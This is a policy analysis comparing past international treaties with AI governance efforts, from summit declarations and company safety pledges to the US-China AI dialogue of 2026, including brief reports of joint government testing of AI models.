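The Montreal Protocol changed countries' behavior mostly without foreign inspectors. The chemicals it controls, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and production and use of the controlled chemicals have fallen by about 98 percent.

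Part of the explanation is that members had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Suppose switching to substitutes would cost a country 3 units, and losing all its trade in CFCs and related products would cost it 10. If it cares only about these costs, it should join once members make up 30 percent of its market. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest, so a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a coordination problem.

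Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties also created a fund to help them pay for the change. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. In the example, if the fund paid half the switching cost, the country would join when members made up only 15 percent of its market.

Substitutes were the third advantage. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop and sell replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. This makes it hard to say how much the treaty achieved by itself, but the companies had less reason to invest in replacements before governments began to restrict CFCs.

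Governments report their own production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. A state could falsify its figures, but atmospheric measurements provide a check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. In 2019 researchers used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists took about six years to notice the problem, but they detected it from air samples, without inspecting factories.

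The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was also binding, and expert teams reviewed its members' emissions reports. It set limits for rich countries but not for developing countries, including China. The United States signed but never ratified it. Most members with limits met them, some by buying credits from others, but global emissions continued to rise.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus an extra 30 percent. But this penalty applied only to members, and Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions applied to non-members, so a country that left would have faced them.

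The Kyoto Protocol might have failed even with better penalties. In the 1990s no cheap substitute could replace coal, oil and gas throughout the economy, whereas CFCs were a small part of it. Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that few companies produce it and they depend on traded goods, in this case advanced chips. However, a government that wants the most capable model has no safer alternative that works as well, and refusing it chips may encourage it to make its own.

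### Cluster munitions

Willing states can also make a treaty without the major military powers, as they did to ban cluster munitions. These are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area, and any that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Wan and colleagues recount how supporters of a ban, frustrated by the need for consensus at the United Nations, began separate talks in 2007. The supporters agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed decisions by vote and included campaign groups. More than 100 states have joined the resulting convention, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

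By the end of 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks of cluster munitions, which contained nearly 180 million small explosives. Britain and Germany accounted for about 100 million of these. Both countries had already been moving away from the older types, but Britain was giving up a kind of weapon it had used in Iraq as recently as 2003.

The treaty has a much weaker effect on countries outside it. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Wan and colleagues write that the treaty has imposed "real reputational costs" on users, but they give no data on whether this reduced use. One piece of evidence for an effect is that the last American manufacturer stopped making the weapons in 2016, partly because of political opposition. That may have slowed production, but the American government still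 sent existing stocks to Ukraine.

Several states on Russia's border, including Finland, Estonia and Latvia, never joined the convention. Lithuania joined but withdrew in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. The states that expected to need the weapons most were the least likely to accept the ban. The convention still reduced the world's stocks, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would cover few frontier models.

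### Legal force and verification compared

Four agreements about weapons cover every combination of legal force and verification.

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | INF Treaty: 2,692 missiles destroyed, ended in 2019 | Biological Weapons Convention: large secret Soviet programme, still in force |
| **Not legally binding** | Iran deal: large cut in enriched uranium, broke down after the United States left in 2018 | 1991 nuclear initiatives: large withdrawals, uncertain Russian compliance |

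The Soviet Union took part in three of the four, which allows a closer comparison than most historical cases. From 1988 to 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev let American inspectors watch the destruction of Soviet missiles. In the same period he repeatedly denied that the country had a biological weapons programme, though according to Leitenberg he certainly knew about it. Both treaties bound his government equally, but only the missile treaty gave foreigners a way to check compliance.

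Inspection may not explain all of the difference. Gorbachev had negotiated the missile treaty himself and wanted it to succeed. He had inherited the biological programme, its military managers lied to him about it, and he was losing political control by the time Western governments confronted him. Missiles are also much easier to count than microbes. States may accept inspection mainly for weapons that they have already decided to give up and that inspectors can easily see, in which case inspected treaties would succeed partly for other reasons.

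The cases fit the table's categories less neatly than it suggests. Iran had already accepted some inspections under a binding agreement, inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and European governments could see American battlefield weapons leave in 1991. Choosing different cases would also change the comparison. New START after 2023 would be grouped with the Biological Weapons Convention as a binding treaty without inspections, yet Russia stayed at or near the treaty's limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention would be grouped with the INF Treaty as a binding treaty with inspections, yet Syria cheated under it.

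With only one well-known case for each combination of legal force and verification, nobody can calculate how much either adds on average, and the pooled studies of treaties cannot settle the question. But the cases can refute some general claims. The Soviet biological programme shows that a binding ban is not always enough, and the 1991 withdrawals show that states can make deep cuts without a treaty or inspectors.

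Verification did not make agreements last, either. The United States withdrew from both verified agreements, and in each case the other side had little power to stop it.

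## AI declarations, company pledges and the first AI treaty

Most international agreements on AI are neither legally binding nor verified. The 1991 pledges on battlefield nuclear weapons weren't either, but in them governments named particular weapons and said what they would do with them. The AI agreements are mostly declarations of principles, with few clauses specific enough for anyone to tell whether a government had broken them. AI companies have made more specific promises to governments, and researchers have tried to measure how well the companies keep them.

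### Four AI summits

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the resulting declaration along with the European Union. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies to deal with them, while accepting that each country might do this in its own way. Outsiders could check almost nothing in the declaration except the plan to meet again in 2024, which the signatories carried out.

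In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU set a more specific goal. They wanted to define the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign their statement. The Paris summit took place in February 2025 without any agreed thresholds. The ministers had only stated an ambition, so nobody could accuse a particular government of breaking its word.

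The Paris statement focused on making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, with little on the dangers of frontier models. About 60 governments and international bodies signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The two refusals suggest that governments attach some weight to such statements.

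Nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, for example through wider access to computing power and training for workers, and its initiatives were voluntary.

| Summit | Signatories | Most specific aim for states | Could an outsider see a failure? |
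|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Meet again in 2024 | Yes, but they met |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Yes, and they agreed none |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60, without the United States and Britain | Support shared projects, such as work on AI's energy use | Hardly |
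| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90, including the United States, China and Britain | Join voluntary projects on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Hardly |

The number of signatures is a poor measure of what a summit achieved. New Delhi's declaration had three times as many as Seoul's but was less demanding of governments on frontier risks. All four texts were very shallow agreements, since none required a government to stop, limit or disclose anything in its own AI programme.

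### The OECD principles and military AI

The OECD's AI Principles of 2019 came before all of these summits. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have adopted them. These governments have made a political commitment to do their best to carry out the Principles, but a government that published a national AI strategy and did little else could still say it had done its best. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a similar recommendation. One unusually concrete clause opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' conduct. But the recommendation sets no threshold for "mass" surveillance, and UNESCO cannot rule on particular cases.

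Golpayegani and colleagues think such texts had less practical effect because they were not binding. That is probably right, but they studied the wording of 13 documents rather than what governments did afterwards. One clear influence is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which appears almost word for word in the Council of Europe's convention and in a very similar form in the EU's AI Act. A declaration was enough to achieve this because agreeing on a definition is a coordination problem.

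In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, though not Russia or China. It calls for armed forces to review the legality of new systems, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. These are concrete actions, unlike most of what the summits called for, but armed forces hold most of the evidence of compliance and have good reasons to keep it secret. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons already required much of what the declaration calls for, so the United States had to change little to follow it.

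A separate series of conferences on military AI has lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed the statement from the first conference, in The Hague in 2023. China did not back the statement from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

### How companies scored on their White House pledges

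In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limitations, but no one was assigned to check whether they did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to assess compliance from the outside. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for evidence each company had itself published by the end of 2024. A company received one point for each item with good enough evidence, which made 480 judgements for the 16 companies. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on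 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 items. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, with 13 percent.

| Commitment, or single item within one | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
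| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% |
| Sharing information with the government (single item) | 12.5% |
| Helping citizens understand AI (single item) | 0% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. (Elsewhere Wang and colleagues give the average as 22.9 percent, but the individual companies' scores average 17 percent.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic received a point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

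A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Some secrecy is also sensible, since describing the defences in detail would help a thief. But at least one company published evidence on each of the three security items, so complete silence was unnecessary.

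Other features of the scoring made the companies look better. Half of them did not make models that produce images or audio but received full marks for labelling such material. Without those automatic points, the overall average would be about 50 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

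The scores do not show how much the pledge changed company behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but companies would do that anyway to attract customers. Researchers would need scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed, to estimate the pledge's effect.

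The wording also left gaps. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so on a strict reading a company could sign it, go on selling weaker models and have no obligations under many of the commitments. The September version partly closed this gap by covering models more powerful than the company's own best one at the time. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as fulfilling them, and that companies report after six months on what they have done.

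### The Seoul commitments and the G7 reports

The company pledge at the Seoul summit was more precise. Sixteen companies, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati ones, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit explaining how it would assess severe risks, what level of risk would be intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

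Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published such frameworks, all of them among the 20 signatories. The eight signatories without one included all three based in mainland China.

Three of the 12 companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit opened. The pledge can therefore account for at most nine. Several of the nine, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. Some of them might have published one eventually without the pledge, so it may only have made them do it sooner.

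A company that publishes a framework still chooses the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it and can rewrite the rule. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders can confirm that a company has published a framework, but not that the framework has reduced the risk.

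In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, adopted a code of conduct for AI developers with 11 recommended actions. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire that lets companies describe how they follow the code. Twenty organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, took part in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. Readers can't calculate a compliance rate from the 20 reports, because no fixed list of companies had to submit one. The framework is useful mainly because every participant gets the same questions, so readers can compare the answers and see who avoided a question.

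### From pledges to institutions and law

The best argument for soft agreements is that they lead to firmer ones. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites several people who considered the commitments a good first step, because pledges are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. It also notes that no binding American rules at the time required companies to keep their pledges.

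The Bletchley summit seems to have left institutions behind. The governments there backed an international scientific report on AI safety, and a large expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since produced several editions. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes within about a week of each other, just before or during the summit. But Britain's grew out of a task force set up months earlier, and neither institute depended on the wording of the declaration. The summit itself probably mattered more, because it gave governments a deadline for having something to announce. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, dropping the word "safety" as politics changed.

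Two laws now require safety frameworks like those in the Seoul pledge. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and may not make false statements about how they follow it. All covered companies must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation by one of the larger companies, less than 0.2 percent of that company's annual revenue.

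The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that refuse, as Meta did. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

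The order of events makes it hard to give the Seoul pledge much credit for either law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including duties for the most powerful models |
| February 2024 | A California senator introduces SB 1047, which would require safety protocols |
| 21 May 2024 | Companies make the Seoul pledge, and EU governments give the AI Act final approval |
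| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul frameworks |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 would probably have existed in some form without the pledge companies made in Seoul. European negotiators had settled the Act's main duties five months before the pledge, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had tried to require written safety plans before the summit. The idea of a safety framework came from the companies themselves.

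The pledge may have had more influence on what the laws contain. By 2025, lawmakers could consult about a dozen published frameworks, up from three, and companies could hardly call a rule unworkable when they were already following something similar. According to SB 53's introductory findings, frameworks are an industry best practice among the major developers, but not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. The pledge had spread the use of frameworks, and its uneven results became an argument for requiring them.

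Companies' existing frameworks may also have encouraged lawmakers to ask for less. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish, follow and report on their own plans. The veto of SB 1047 and heavy lobbying explain much of the retreat, but the frameworks also offered a compromise that companies could accept. A law that copies what most of the large companies already do requires little change from them. It has more effect on companies that would not otherwise have published a framework, or that might later want to abandon theirs.

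Both laws regulate companies, not governments, and neither California nor the EU has promised another government that it will keep its rules. The missile export regime also relied on domestic law, but its members first agreed on common guidelines. No such agreement requires China, for example, to impose the duties in SB 53 on its own developers.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe designed its AI convention to bind states, but the duties are loose. The convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as privacy, equality, transparency and accountability, so a state whose existing laws are good enough need only maintain them. Parties must also have ways to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must consider whether some uses need a ban, but each party decides that for itself.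 By Abbott and colleagues' measures, the convention has high obligation but low precision and delegation, like the first ozone treaty.

The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party chooses between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them.

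The exemptions matter most for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Those activities must still respect international law, but the convention creates no international body to rule on whether they do. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could probably train a very dangerous model in a secret military laboratory without the convention applying.

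Each party must submit a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. A conference of the parties can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. In the 2022 meta-analysis, this kind of oversight was not associated with better results.

In late October 2026 the convention was still four ratifications short of entering into force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova, as the Council of Europe announced. That changed little inside the EU, where the AI Act had been law since 2024. EU countries have not signed individually because the EU acts for them on this treaty, so the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members will probably have to come from the 15 other European states that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Because of the waiting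 period, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027, even if enough states ratified before the end of December 2026.

The AI convention could still become more demanding. Its preamble says that states may add further agreements on specific issues, as they did after the first ozone treaty. But the ozone negotiators had a clearer problem, with a short list of chemicals to restrict, and the main producing countries took part in the talks. China has not signed the AI convention, and the United States has not ratified it.

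### Autonomous weapons

The convention leaves out military AI, which states address in separate negotiations in Geneva. Since 2014, they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which states added the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

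In November 2026 the parties met to decide what to do next. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the last session ran until after four in the morning.

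ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not say whether it would be a treaty. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says the rules could be binding or optional. The meeting's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

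The experts in Geneva have made some progress, but it is small. Since 2023 they had been working on elements of a possible agreement without deciding what legal form it would take. They now have a mandate to develop the actual rules and a deadline for finishing them, but they are still divided over the legal form.

Postponing that question may be sensible, because states might agree on the content more easily if they did not have to accept the form first. The usual argument for non-binding agreements is that governments can conclude them quickly, but that has not happened here. After more than a decade, the main result is 11 guiding principles from 2019, under which international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and humans remain responsible for using them. States that oppose a treaty also have little reason to hurry over a weaker text. Activists told ABC News that drones able to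 choose their own targets had already struck in a few conflicts, although armies had not yet deployed them widely.

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one without the consensus rule. According to The News International, some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to do this, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2007. They would have broad support, since 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly in December 2024 for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

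A treaty made this way would probably not include the United States, Russia or Israel, all leading developers of such weapons. It might still cover more of the future users than a similar treaty on frontier models would, because armed drones are cheap and dozens of countries can buy or build them. If most of those countries gave up the fully autonomous kind, manufacturers would have fewer customers, though the armies most likely to use the weapons in a major war could still make their own.

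## Joint AI testing and the US–China dialogue

Government experts have tested AI models together since 2024, but only with colleagues from friendly countries. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents, though neither government has given much detail about how these will work.

### What the government institutes tested together

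In November 2024, government AI institutes met in San Francisco and launched an international network. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The network ran three joint exercises in its first year.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, answering only from a supplied text, use of several languages |
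| February 2025 | Singapore | Two open-weight models, which anyone can download | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | A mix of open-weight and closed models | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, hacking |

In the first exercise, the teams found that small differences in procedure and the techniques companies use to make a model cheaper to run could both change its score. Two governments could therefore run what they thought was the same test on the same model and reach different conclusions. American and Soviet seismologists had a similar problem in 1959, when each side chose its own data.

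The February exercise was larger. Teams from nine members used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, in languages from French to Telugu, to see whether the models would help with crimes, reveal private information or infringe copyright. They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic grader both varied by language.

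The exercises mainly produced lessons about testing, such as adapting translated prompts to the local culture and trying out an automatic grader before relying on it. After the third exercise, the organizers also advised testers to read the record of each step an agent took, because a pass or fail can hide the reason for the result. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the institutes follow this advice in their confidential work. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise.

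Britain and the United States went further in late 2024 by jointly testing two models before their release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their hacking tests gave conflicting results for o1. In the American test, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. The British test used 47 challenges, most of them private. At the easier "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 percent, compared with 46 percent for the best comparison model. The results may differ because the teams used different tasks, not because either made a mistake. But a government with only one of these results could have misjudged whether o1 was an advance.

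No published account of these exercises describes a company delaying or cancelling a release because of them. The models in the network's first two exercises were already public. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic and OpenAI released their models roughly on schedule. The two institutes published their findings two to four weeks after the releases.

Testing has led to repairs, however. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to changes. The British case comes close to a verifiable safety gain because the foreign testers can try the same attack again after the repair. But it depended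 on a company willing to give them access.

### What rivals could share

American and Chinese experts could not simply copy this arrangement, because a test that exposes a model's weaknesses also shows a rival how to exploit them. In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues considered whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or let a partner do harm, for example by tampering with shared software. They concluded that two areas looked suitable for cooperation, namely methods of verifying what others are doing with AI and shared protocols for handling risks.

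Verification research is a natural choice for joint work because neither side is likely to trust a tool the other built alone. Joint work on protocols is even safer. A common form for reporting incidents, for example, reveals almost nothing about how to train a better model.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions about the most difficult steps, so the test itself may be useful to an attacker. The results are sensitive too, because they would show a rival what the model can do. But the two sides could compare methods without exchanging questions or scores. For example, they could agree on how many attempts to give a model, how to check an automatic grader and what level of human skill to use for comparison. Most of the lessons from the network's exercises are about methods like these.

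Some Chinese scholars have similar ideas. One, quoted in *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*, considers a broad agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow topics, including technical exchanges on evaluation, crisis simulations, shared terminology and communication about incidents. She also warns that one country might mistake a malfunction in another's AI system for a deliberate attack.

The United States would start with better access to the other side's models. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so American officials can test them without asking, but Chinese officials cannot download the leading American models. American officials tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported that agents built on the most secure one were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent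 AI risks* lists China's access to American models and the treatment of open-source models among the issues the talks need to settle.

Suspicion of espionage could also end even a harmless exchange, as it did with the two countries' weapons laboratories in the 1990s.

### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the discussions modest.

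One difficulty was that the two countries sent different kinds of delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese delegation, according to Brookings, included political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a difference in purpose. China treated the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations, somewhat like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. Neither aim is unreasonable, but the Group of Scientific Experts had an easier task because its members all came to work on the same technical problem.

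The one concrete result of this period was a statement by Biden and Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published it. The United States had already adopted this position as policy and had stated it jointly with Britain and France in 2022. The position was newer for China, though there is no sign that China had been planning to let a machine make the decision. The statement therefore probably required almost no change from either country, and it gave neither any way to check the other's command systems.

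The statement may still have been worth making. If each government privately feared that the other was automating its nuclear forces, a public denial could slightly reduce the pressure to do the same. But the statement does not cover AI systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response, and a president with five minutes to act on a machine's false warning would still formally be in control.

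The Geneva talks then lapsed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of American administration, and attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official conversation about AI.

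When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would resume talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Details remained scarce over the summer. A former American diplomat warned in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past talks had turned into airings of grievances or stopped because of unrelated disputes.

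### The September agreement

Expectations were low before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. According to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump had recently dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity's survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and the Chinese leadership and state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of spreading fear to help the United States.

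The AI talks took place alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had discussed AI during their economic consultations. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

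After the presidents met, each government published its own account. The accounts agree on the main points but differ in several details, and the differences grew in November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
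| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, September | Absent from the passage on the dialogue | Xi said AI must remain under human control |
| Military use, November | Bessent said the presidents agreed that humans must be involved | No mention |
| Human control, November | Bessent expected to discuss keeping human judgement in command | Xi said both countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

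"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text, as given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to AI throughout. The difference may be only stylistic, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If American officials ever adopted that narrower meaning, they could decide that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

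The Chinese list gave the agreement three sentences, between paragraphs on drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs but quoted Beijing analyst Wang Zichen, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts might make the relationship more durable.

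In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Such an exchange would be the closest the two governments had come to the work of the international network, and they could share their methods without revealing results.

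### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain at least three versions of the rule:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
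- AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These three rules would restrict armed forces very differently. An air defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but probably not the other two. The third rule could allow a general to approve an invasion and then let machines choose every target, because a human was involved in launching the invasion.

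Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, mentions no military rule. It attributes the call for human control to Xi alone, not to an agreement between the two presidents. In the English version on the Chinese government's website, Xi wanted to guard against AI's "safety risks". Another English version, which Xinhua published less than an hour later, used "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. A negotiator who asks for cooperation on *anquan* might be thinking of a model that escapes its developers' control, a foreign cyberattack or a threat to the Communist Party's rule. Lonergan notes that China sees AI partly as a question of the party's own security.

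Bessent may be right even though China has not confirmed his account. Leaders often discuss more than their officials publish, and the reported understanding is compatible with what Xi has said publicly. But until China states the rule in its own words, nobody can accuse it of breaking the rule. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

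The understanding also does not amount to a wider acceptance of limits. Euronews headlined its report that day *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

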